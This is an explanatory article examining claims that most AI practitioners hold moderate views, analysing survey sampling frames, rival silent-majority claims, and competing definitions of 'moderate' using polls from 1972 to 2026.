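# Are most people in AI moderates? How to assess claims about a silent majority of AI practitioners

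## The claim that most people in AI are moderates, and who makes it

People who work in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how fast companies should develop it. The public hears most of that argument from a small number of executives, investors, well-known scientists and campaigners. People who agree on little else often reply that these voices give a false picture of the field, because a few loud extremists drown out most practitioners, who hold calmer and more moderate views. "Practitioners" here means everyone whose work is to research, build or deploy AI systems. The people who make this claim don't agree on what "moderate" means, and they usually attribute their own opinion to the quiet majority.

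### The camps in September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Both are frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models. In a resignation post quoted in NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, Coxon accused them of "gambling with our lives". Reporters soon began describing the sides in the argument and identified more than two.

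On 15 September Africanews described three camps. Doomers fear that AI will bring catastrophe. Africanews counted among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little or no regulation. Africanews named the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. It described the third camp, between these two, as "a cautious middle".

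Africanews placed only companies in that middle: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It said they were cautious because large corporations usually avoid ending up on the wrong side of a political fight. It named no ordinary researchers or engineers there and did not estimate how many people belong to any camp.

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from 26 September, lists groups that don't fit neatly into three camps. It separates accelerationists from a more nationalistic "tech right", and safety researchers and advocates from effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much of that safety work. It also includes a populist right around the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, concentrate on harms already under way, including biased facial recognition and mass surveillance,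 and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Adherents of "AI as a normal technology" reject both utopian and dystopian accounts. Someone in either of these last two groups could claim to stand between the doomers and the accelerationists. But an ethicist may want far tighter rules on today's products than a cautious corporation does, and counting both in a single "moderate majority" would hide that disagreement.

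### Rival claims to the same majority

A silent majority is a large group who share a view but do not express it in public. The phrase became famous on 3 November 1969, when US President Richard Nixon gave a televised speech on the Vietnam War, *The Great Silent Majority* (Nixon, 1969). He contrasted a "vocal minority" of anti-war demonstrators with "the great silent majority of my fellow Americans", whose support he asked for.

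Participants in the AI dispute have made similar appeals since at least 2023, mostly in their own words. By early May 2023 Yann LeCun, the third of the 2018 Turing laureates and then chief AI scientist at Meta, had called it a "simple fact" that people "terrified of AGI are rarely the people who actually build AI models". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at least as well as a person on most tasks.) *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be …*, a post by the blogger jai (2023), a critic, is the source of that quotation. A reader's comment under the post quotes LeCun going further: "almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is eminently doable". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor 2023) reports that in June LeCun told a press event in Paris that the idea of a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous".

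jai answered with a majority claim for the opposite side. LeCun was misrepresenting the field, jai wrote, and the belief that AI had a decent chance of being extremely dangerous "appears to be the dominant perspective among experts". The evidence was a set of quotations from Hinton, Bengio and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a later video script based on the post, jai still denied that researchers agree that their work is safe, but wrote only of "a growing share of experts" who share the worry. A handful of prominent quotations can refute the idea that no serious expert is worried. It cannot show what most experts think, or even that the worried share is growing. LeCun's quoted remarks came with no count either.

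In April 2025, a University College London team that had surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. That complaint could be true even if the field had no moderate majority.

The fullest claim that such a majority exists came that October in *The Majority AI View*, by the technology writer Anil Dash (2025). Dash describes "the reasonable majority of those in tech" as engineers, product managers and others who find large language models (the systems behind chatbots) useful, dislike the hype, and want everyone to treat AI as a normal technology. Dash says they keep quiet because repeated layoffs and "enforced conformity" have made them fear for their careers. Dash's evidence is that "virtually 100% of tech experts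 I talk to" feel this way. This evidence comes from one person's conversations, and someone who publishes criticism of AI hype will tend to hear from people who share it.

People alarmed about AI also claim silent support within the field. Coxon's post said that "the people building AI" sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that many executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected supporting statements from eight other people, six of whom then worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and remarked that the employees replying to Coxon seemed to have been holding back their agreement. One of the eight, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above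 10%, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported. Another, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone. That is a weaker claim than Coxon's, and eight volunteers are thin evidence about companies with thousands of staff.

Commentators also disagree about which opinions go unheard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the public hears too little of current employees' worry about extinction, because cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission discourage them from talking about it. Lambert (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint on 10 September in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writing that "some of the most extreme" views about risk had reached the masses.

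One version of the claim attributes a bleak view to the silent majority, and the speaker deplores that view. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, describes what its author, speaking only for themselves, considers the industry's most common vision of how future institutions will work. According to the essay, people whisper this vision or don't voice it at all. They expect humans to lose their primacy as competition pushes owners and managers to hand their companies over to machines. That outcome is not moderate, though a person could expect it calmly.

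Some of these claims are compatible because they describe different groups. Dash describes engineers and product managers across the technology industry, while Coxon describes the staff of two companies. Most of the larger group could be bored by extinction scenarios even if most of the smaller group are deeply worried by them.

### Two early attempts to settle the matter by polling

Arguments of this kind call for a count. The population is everyone the claim is about, and the sample is the people who are questioned. A sample supports a claim about a population only if it was drawn from that population and resembles the rest of it. Taylor's article on LeCun opens with a poll of 119 chief executives at an invitation-only Yale summit, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. In that poll, 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The poll is not evidence about the people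 who build AI, because it sampled a different population.

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, put the question to a more relevant group half a century earlier. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in the field or close to it. Most thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

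Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, a history based on archival records, recounts that Michie first gave the questionnaire to participants at a June 1972 conference on Lake Como about the social effects of the research. They received one copy for the first day and another for the last, and he later sent it to the larger group. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such polls, notes in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that the article gives few details. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67, whether others declined, or how many skipped the takeover question, and he presented the results as "samples of subjective opinion" for want of anything more objective.

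Even with a perfect sample, the result would not show whether most computer scientists in 1972 were moderates, because two different groups could be called that. About half of those surveyed dismissed machine takeover, and somewhat under half took the risk seriously without thinking it overwhelming.

The second poll began as a rebuttal to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of machines far more capable than humans. Bostrom had drawn on surveys of AI researchers, and Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to show that the real experts thought otherwise. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the design. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's main American scientific association, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, honoured for sustained contributions, usually over ten years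 or more. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, followed by a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

Eighty Fellows (41%) answered and 113 did not. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a subtitle to the effect that few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity".

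In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that the poll contained no question about a threat. By their account, Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so took anyone who expected superintelligence later than that to be unworried. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" in the survey, yet he was one of the best-known scientists warning about the risk. Bostrom also thought that the forecasts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and his book did not depend on superintelligence being near.

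The objection succeeds because timing and danger are separate questions. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 40 years can still think it likely to end badly, just as people worry now about the climate of 2060, and one who expects it in ten years can look forward to it. Only the 20 Fellows who answered "never", a quarter of those who responded, gave an answer that bears directly on the threat, since superintelligence can't harm anyone if it is never built.

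Dafoe and Russell's own use of survey data also needs care. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Unlike Etzioni's survey, this one asked about harm, but the figure combines the two outcomes, and Dafoe and Russell did not say how many of the 100 had replied. In his published response, dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his article as a source of "unique data" but did not address its missing question about harm.

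Michie and Etzioni both had people choose among a few categories. Many later researchers have asked for a number instead, often an extinction-risk estimate, meaning the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Summaries of these numbers use the mean (the sum of the answers divided by how many there are) or the median (the middle answer when they are sorted). Suppose five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 20% because one very worried person raises it without affecting the median. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make the group look relaxed or frightened by choosing which one to report.

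Neither average shows how many people hold a moderate view. If the five answers were 0%, 0%, 5%, 95% and 95%, the median would still be 5%, even though four of the five would be at an extreme.

### Number, silence and influence

The usual claim that most people in AI are moderates combines three assertions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. One is that most practitioners hold moderate views. To test this, a researcher has to define "practitioner" and "moderate", ask a question that fits those definitions, and reach enough of the right people. Etzioni surveyed a relevant group, but his question didn't test whether most of them held moderate views.

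The claim about silence is that these moderates do not speak up. Nobody can establish that by reading posts, interviews and resignation letters, since the people in question write none. Testing it requires comparing what practitioners say under their own names with what they say anonymously. Until someone does that, anyone can claim the silent as supporters, and Dash and Coxon can do so for opposite causes. Quiet people may also have no settled opinion, or may prefer to get on with their work.

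Opinion surveys provide little evidence about who steers AI development. Better evidence is who sets budgets and release dates at the frontier companies, who can stop a project, and what the companies do when caution costs them money. A majority can lack this kind of power. Dash thinks the moderate majority does, and blames the resulting products on the "authoritarian extremists" who run the big platforms. The cautious middle in Africanews is instead a few very powerful corporations, whose public positions don't show what their employees think. LeCun's phrase "the people who actually build AI models" suggests that those who build the systems are also in charge of them, but an engineer can spend years training a model and have no say in whether the company releases it.

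## Choosing whose views to count

A researcher who wants to know what most AI practitioners think needs a list of people to ask. Pollsters can draw the names of doctors and lawyers from a register because those professions require a licence, but nobody needs a licence to train neural networks, and no authority keeps a register of the people who train them. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found "no readily available list" of AI experts even for the United States alone, so they had to build their own.

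A survey's sampling frame is the list from which researchers choose whom to invite. Anyone not on the list has no chance to answer, however many invitations the researchers send.

### Authors, members and speakers

Many surveys draw their samples from people who have published papers at the leading AI conferences. Their names are public, the papers usually give an employer or an email address, and expert reviewers have vetted the work. This approach leaves out everyone who builds AI without writing papers, such as engineers who keep training runs going and company scientists whose employers keep their results secret. It also includes people who have since left the field, such as a doctoral student who co-wrote one paper and then went to work for a bank.

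A sample of authors on arXiv, the free online archive where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review, covers more of the field than a sample of conference authors. It includes company scientists and students who never submit to a conference or never have a paper accepted, but it still leaves out people who don't write papers.

A learned society can survey its own community, as AAAI (2025) did for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and about a fifth were students. By region, 53% came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Respondents chose which themes to answer, so results on single topics come from smaller and more interested groups. Slightly over 55% took the questions on machine reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own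 research. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that only 36% took the questions on how public perceptions of AI compare with reality. Its percentages therefore describe about 170 people who were interested enough to answer those questions.

Pew Research Center listed everyone who had published or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included large research conferences, trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo, and meetings on ethics, law and government, so the list covered people who sell, apply or help to regulate AI and never publish research. After removing anyone who lived outside the United States, Pew had 8,377 names. It emailed the 7,933 for whom it had an address and received 1,013 completed surveys, all in English. To qualify, people only had to confirm that they lived in the country and that their work or research related to AI in some way,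 so a lawyer who has never trained a model could count as an expert. McClain and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to estimate the make-up of the AI workforce.

### Standing panels, risk specialists and a summit

Other researchers pick respondents for what they know about the future or about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions in successive waves. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A standing panel helps track changes of opinion, since a shift between waves is less likely to come from a change in who answered. However, it leaves out practitioners who are unwilling to keep writing down probabilities.

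Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 272 people took part. The team recruited them through professional networks, a public self-nomination form, participants' nominations of colleagues, and emails to a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nearly all (269) had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

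This panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The result reflects the views of specialists in AI risk. An engineer who had spent ten years improving chatbots but never worked on their risks would have struggled to qualify. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts who nominate themselves for such a survey may be more concerned than experts in general.

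The narrowest frame comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small 2026 meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risk, much of it from AI. In February the organisers polled people who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. This is a sensible group to ask about the views of AI safety leaders, but it is a poor guide to practitioners in general, because people who consider the danger negligible seldom make a career of preventing it. The organisers noted that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve attention.

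### How far the frame moves the answer

The effect is clearest when different groups answer the same question at the same time, because neither wording nor date can then explain the difference. In LEAP, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Practitioners also differ among themselves. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

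Comparisons between separate surveys take more care. The summit attendees gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. The 1,321 conference authors who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The middle half of the summit answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest of the 59 was 5%, the same as the conference authors' median.

The questions were not the same, though. The authors estimated the chance that future AI advances would ever cause the outcome, while the summit attendees estimated the chance of the outcome from any cause before 2100. The deadline should have lowered the attendees' figures, but including other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague, should have raised them. One attendee did attribute most of their estimate to effects such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. The authors were also asked about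 disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, while the attendees were asked only about "permanent" disempowerment. Another attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and added a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

More than two years of rapid AI progress also separate the surveys, and some authors may have become more worried since 2023. But the LEAP answers, collected after the summit poll, suggest that the later date alone does not explain a figure like 25%. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 10% to an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity this century if AI progresses rapidly, and 2% if it progresses slowly. The comparison is rough, because that outcome is easier to reach than extinction but excludes a loss of control that kills no one.

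*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) provides a comparison with closer wording. The researchers put an adapted version of the question the authors had answered, with AI still as the cause, to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%, against a mean of 16.2% among the authors. Here too the date differed, the researchers had added a qualification to the question, and people picked a range instead of typing a number. But such a large gap with nearly the same wording makes it likely that the summit's high figure is due more to who attended than to how the organisers phrased the question.

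The second pair of surveys concerns a milder question, whether AI will do good. In the Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that 56% of their experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 33% of practitioners took a favourable view of its long-term effect on society, while 51% took a negative one. Whether the field looks optimistic or gloomy therefore depends on which survey is quoted.

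Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and asked participants to pass the survey on. They kept 76 practitioners, mostly in Europe. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 33% would be about 11 points either way, which is not enough to reach 56%. But neither survey sampled randomly from all practitioners, so the usual margin of error understates the uncertainty in both.

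Several differences in the questions could contribute. Pew asked about the United States over 20 years, while Loakman and Lin asked about society over roughly ten. A person might expect the United States to gain from AI while the world as a whole loses. The shorter horizon probably matters little, because the practitioners' average scores for AI's effect today and in ten years were almost identical, at 2.54 and 2.57 on a five-point scale. The surveys were also close in date, with Pew's conducted between August and October 2024 and Loakman and Lin's in 2025.

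Loakman and Lin's public respondents were also gloomier than Pew's, with 10% favourable against 17%. Some of the gap may therefore come from the question asked or from surveying people in Europe, rather than from which practitioners answered. This is weak evidence, because the two teams also recruited the public in different ways.

The mix of respondents within each sampling frame also matters. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected a positive effect, so a sample with more women would have produced a lower total. But the women alone would still have given 36%, so gender balance cannot explain the whole difference from 33%. More likely causes are country, type of work, and whether respondents speak at trade events, where people with something to sell have reason to be hopeful. Neither survey can show how much each contributed.

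### Engineers, frontier staff and people outside the English-speaking field

Three groups are hard to find in all these results, and a claim about "most people in AI" includes all of them.

Surveys that sample from lists of authors miss engineers who do not publish. Pew's sample from trade events includes some of them, but mainly those chosen to speak. Loakman and Lin did not require publications, and their industry category included developers of applied AI software, but only 33 industry professionals responded, alongside 69 academics. Loakman and Lin then dropped anyone in either group who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below three out of five, which cut the 102 practitioners to 76. This rule removes people who chose the wrong category by mistake, but it may also remove modest people and engineers who deploy models daily without knowing much about how others train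 them.

Staff at frontier companies have the closest view of the most capable systems. Saeri and colleagues counted them separately and found nine among the 227 participants who named a type of employer, or 4%. In a group that small, one person changing their answer moves a percentage by 11 points. AAAI's "corporate research" and Pew's "private companies or businesses" group these staff with employees of every other kind of firm. Loakman and Lin deliberately collected only broad personal information because some respondents might disagree with their employer's public position. Protecting respondents this way gets franker answers, but readers cannot tell how many of them came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

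Practitioners in China and others who do not work in English are also poorly represented. Pew excluded them by limiting its study to the United States. Loakman and Lin offered their questionnaire only in English and had few respondents from East Asia. In the Delphi study, 17 of the 211 people who gave a region were in Asia. AAAI had a larger share from Asia, at 20%, but that figure covers the whole continent, not just China.

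An older survey shows how underrepresented researchers in some countries can be. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and compared the respondents with the membership of the field's main society. Researchers in China made up 9% of the society's members but 3% of respondents. The shares were 5% and 1% for India, and 5% and 0.8% for Japan. The United States had 35% of the members and 58% of the respondents. The team had posted the survey on the Chinese platform WeChat, but more than a third of respondents had heard of it through Twitter.

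### Reweighting a lopsided sample

When researchers know the make-up of a population, they can correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, which means counting some answers more heavily than others. Pew Research Center does this in its surveys of American adults, whose characteristics as a population it knows. It could not do so for AI experts, so it published their answers unweighted. Anyone can still weight the answers to match several plausible make-ups and check whether the conclusion changes.

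Michael and colleagues asked whether private firms have too much influence over the direction of NLP research. Among those who took a side, 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry agreed. The sample was 73% academic and 22% industrial. Leaving aside the few in other jobs, that is a mix of about 77 to 23, and the combined figure is

0.77 × 82% + 0.23 × 58% ≈ 76%.

(The survey's own total was 74%, which also includes people in government and non-profit jobs and leaves out those who took no side.) Now suppose that the true population is mostly industrial, with 30 academics for every 70 people in industry. The same answers give

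0.30 × 82% + 0.70 × 58% ≈ 65%.

Agreement has fallen by 11 points even though nobody has changed their mind. "Most agree" still holds under any mix of the two groups, because more than half of each group agrees.

On the Pew question about trust in companies, by contrast, the result depends on the mix of experts. Little or no confidence was expressed by 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts. The combined figure is 55% if university experts make up 77% of the population, and 45% if they make up 30%. It exceeds half only if their share is above about 52%, so anyone who reports that most experts distrust AI companies is also assuming that at least that many work at universities.

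Reweighting cannot supply the views of people the survey left out. Michael and colleagues reported results only for people who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues within three years, and 62% of the industry respondents described their jobs as publication-oriented. Raising the weight of "industry" to 70% makes these roughly 70 people represent a whole workforce. It gives more weight to company researchers who publish, without adding any views from engineers who don't. Similarly, China's 3% of the sample is about ten people. Counting each of them three times would match China's share of the society's membership, but the result would still depend on ten people who answered an English-language survey.

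### Matching the frame to the claim

The rule is to write down the population named in the claim before looking at any survey, then check whether the sampling frame could have included every kind of person in it. If some could not have been included, the honest options are to survey them separately or to narrow the claim to the people the frame covers. For example, a claim about "most people in AI" might be narrowed to "Most authors at leading conferences gave a figure of 5% or less."

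A short calculation shows how much the people outside the frame can matter. Let *c* be the share of the population that the frame covers, and *p* the share of covered people who hold the view. The true share then lies between *c* × *p*, if nobody outside the frame holds the view, and *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*), if everybody outside does. Suppose, for illustration, that conference authors are 20% of all practitioners and that 90% of them are moderates by some agreed definition. The share of moderates among all practitioners could then be anywhere from 18% to 98%.

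A frame covering less than half of a population can never establish a majority by itself, even if everyone on it agrees. Anyone claiming a majority also needs some reason to think that the missing people resemble the ones who answered. One way to look for a reason is to compare academics with company researchers in the same survey. If the two groups agree closely, it is more plausible that engineers outside the frame agree too, and if they differ as much as they do over trust in companies, it is less plausible.

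None of the sampling frames described here fits Dash's claim about a "reasonable majority" in tech. Testing it would require sampling tech workers through their employers or professional networks, whether or not they had published a paper or spoken at a conference. For Coxon's claim, a few hundred answers from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could be enough, but no number of answers from conference authors elsewhere could test it.

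## Defining a moderate

Even a survey of every AI practitioner couldn't show how many are moderates without a definition of "moderate". People use the word for at least four attitudes. Ambivalent practitioners expect AI to bring both large benefits and large risks. Unsure practitioners have no firm expectation, and indifferent ones don't think AI will matter much either way. Gradualists have firm views about policy and want step-by-step measures, such as safety tests before release, rather than a ban or no regulation.

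The same person can be moderate in one of these ways and extreme in another. A researcher who expects AI to find new medicines but also to give a few companies dangerous power is ambivalent about AI, but may want the government to take over those companies immediately. Someone with no idea what AI will do may conclude that nobody should build more of it until its effects are known.

### Five groups of AI scientists

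Science communication researchers Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard made the most direct attempt to sort practitioners by attitude. In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), they divided 2,352 AI scientists into groups by the risks and benefits they expected. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups in a set of answers, rather than deciding in advance which answers counted as ambivalent or positive.

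The method starts by assuming that the sample contains a small number of groups, say three, each with its own typical score on every question. A computer adjusts the typical scores and group sizes to make the answers people gave as probable as possible, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The researchers repeat this with four groups, five and so on, and compare the results using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra groups. Finally, they name each group based on its typical scores. The names, and to some extent the number of groups, depend on the researchers' judgment.

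*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bao and her co-authors classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, 28.8% as ambiguous, 20.6% as positive, 9.5% as sceptical and 0.2% as indifferent. In a parallel survey of the public, 21.2% were ambivalent, 45.9% ambiguous, 4.4% positive and 25.3% sceptical. "Sceptical" here means expecting high risks and few benefits, whereas in arguments about extinction a sceptic is usually someone who doubts the danger.

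An earlier analysis of what is evidently the same survey gave a different picture. In the doctoral dissertation *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) used a closely related method called latent class analysis, which works with categories instead of numerical scores. Bao excluded respondents who worked in the arts and humanities or outside AI, which left 2,199, and again found five groups.

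| Group | Typical expectations (as defined in the dissertation) | Dissertation, 2022 | Article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks, high benefits | 41% | 40.9% |
| Ambiguous | Middling risks, middling benefits | 9% | 28.8% |
| Positive | Low risks, high benefits | 23% | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | High risks, low benefits | 21% | 9.5% |
| Indifferent | Low risks, low benefits | 6% | 0.2% |

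The ambivalent share is almost identical in the two analyses, which is a good reason to trust it. But the ambiguous share tripled, and the sceptical share fell by more than half. The small difference in who was included can't explain changes of that size. Many people evidently gave answers near the border between groups, so the group they were placed in depended on the method.

The survey polled scientists based in the United States in March and April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various consequences, on a scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". The dissertation's final analysis used four benefits (a stronger economy, national security, better health and help against terrorism) and four risks (greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs). Bao counted "likely", "very likely" and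 "certain" together as high.

Respondents judged only how likely each consequence was, not how bad it would be, so the "ambivalent" label doesn't measure how worried they were. A scientist who thought AI would probably both displace some workers and strengthen the economy could fall into the ambivalent group without being very troubled. The list of consequences also left out loss of human control, so the 41% could include both people who dismiss that danger and people who are very worried about it.

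Mixed expectations extend to catastrophe. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 68.3% of respondents thought good consequences of superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad consequences such as human extinction. So about a third of all respondents were optimistic on balance but took the possibility of disaster seriously.

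Being ambivalent about consequences also doesn't put someone in the middle on policy. Bao asked scientists to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient. The ambivalent group averaged 2.19, well on the side of disagreement, and even the positive group averaged 2.60. Yet the ambivalent scientists also leaned towards agreeing (3.32) that regulating AI may significantly slow important scientific progress. They tended to see existing rules as inadequate and to think new ones may slow progress, but we can't tell from the groups' averages whether they would have chosen adequate regulation or faster progress if they couldn't have both.

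### Four shares from two surveys

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers a simpler question, which was how AI's benefits compared with its risks. They analysed answers from 4,260 researchers. According to Tech Brew, 54% said the benefits were greater, 33% said the two were about equal and 9% said the risks were greater.

Someone who wants to state the share of moderates in AI can now choose from at least four numbers:

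- 33% said that risks and benefits are about equal.
- 41% are ambivalent in the study by Bao, Calice and Brossard.
- 70% are either ambivalent or ambiguous in that study (40.9% + 28.8%).
- 87% said that the benefits equal or exceed the risks (33% + 54%).

Every figure comes from a real survey of thousands of researchers, and the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest.

The 33% figure is defensible if the writer describes it as the share who see risks and benefits as roughly balanced. It still combines people who think both are enormous with people who think both are trivial, because the question was only about how the two compare. The typical respondent was an optimist, since 54% chose "benefits exceed risks", so people who chose the middle option, "about equal", were less enthusiastic than most of their colleagues.

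The 41% figure is a defensible measure of ambivalence, and it holds up when the method changes. It supports the claim that the largest single group of AI scientists expected both substantial good and substantial harm, but it isn't evidence that they were calm.

The 70% could reasonably describe people whose views are not one-sided, since it leaves out those who saw mainly risks, those who saw mainly benefits and the very few who saw little of either. But it combines people with strong expectations in both directions and people with middling ones, and it depends heavily on the method. With the groups from the dissertation, the same sum falls to 50% (41% + 9%).

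The 87% figure is not a defensible measure of moderation because it includes the more than half of respondents who took one side of the question and excludes everyone who took the other. A pessimist could use the same trick in reverse, pooling "about equal" with "risks exceed benefits" to claim that 42% of researchers are moderates and the rest are enthusiasts.

A second question from the same survey gives an idea of who is hiding in the 87%. Tech Brew reported that 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. At most 13% of respondents fell outside the 87%. Even if every one of those wanted maximum speed, which is unlikely, at least 16% of the whole sample must have wanted it and also counted among the 87%. So nearly one in five of these supposed moderates agreed with half of the accelerationist position. (The survey question did not mention the other half, little or no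 regulation.)

None of the four numbers measures gradualism. The question about speed comes closer, but the roughly four in ten respondents who opposed developing AI as quickly as possible could include both people who want companies to take a little more time and people who want them to stop. To find gradualists, researchers have to offer respondents positions at both ends and count those who reject both.

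*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It covered AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems able to perceive and feel. Two thirds (66%) of the researchers disagreed with government bans on such systems, and 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them. These figures add up to 144%, so at least 44% must reject both positions, and at most 66% can. (Each respondent saw a random half of the statements, so this assumes that the two halves were alike.) Defining a moderate as someone who rejects both positions would therefore give a share in that range on this unusual issue. The definition is defensible because it excludes people at both ends and states what moderates reject.

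### Why averages mislead

Researchers often reduce a person's answers to one score. They might code each answer from −2 (wants far fewer limits on AI) to +2 (wants far more) and take the average. One practitioner might want every large training run to require a government licence (+2) but also think companies should be free to train on any book or picture without permission (−2). Another might answer "neither agree nor disagree" to both questions. Both would average zero, but their views differ, and a law that pleased one would probably not please the other.

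Political scientists have debated this problem for years in studies of American voters. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), David Broockman argued that left-right scores measure how consistently someone takes one side and are a poor measure of how extreme the person's positions are. A voter who holds very left-wing views on some issues and very right-wing views on others gets a score in the centre. On this account, many "moderates" do not want moderate policies, so a politician who offered a compromise on every issue would not represent their views.

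Anthony Fowler and colleagues replied in *Moderates* (2023) that this explains only some of the people in the middle. Their statistical model separates people who get a centrist score because they hold centrist views from those whose mixture of views doesn't fit any left-right scale and those who weren't paying attention to the questions. They estimated that most Americans who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers hold genuinely centrist views.

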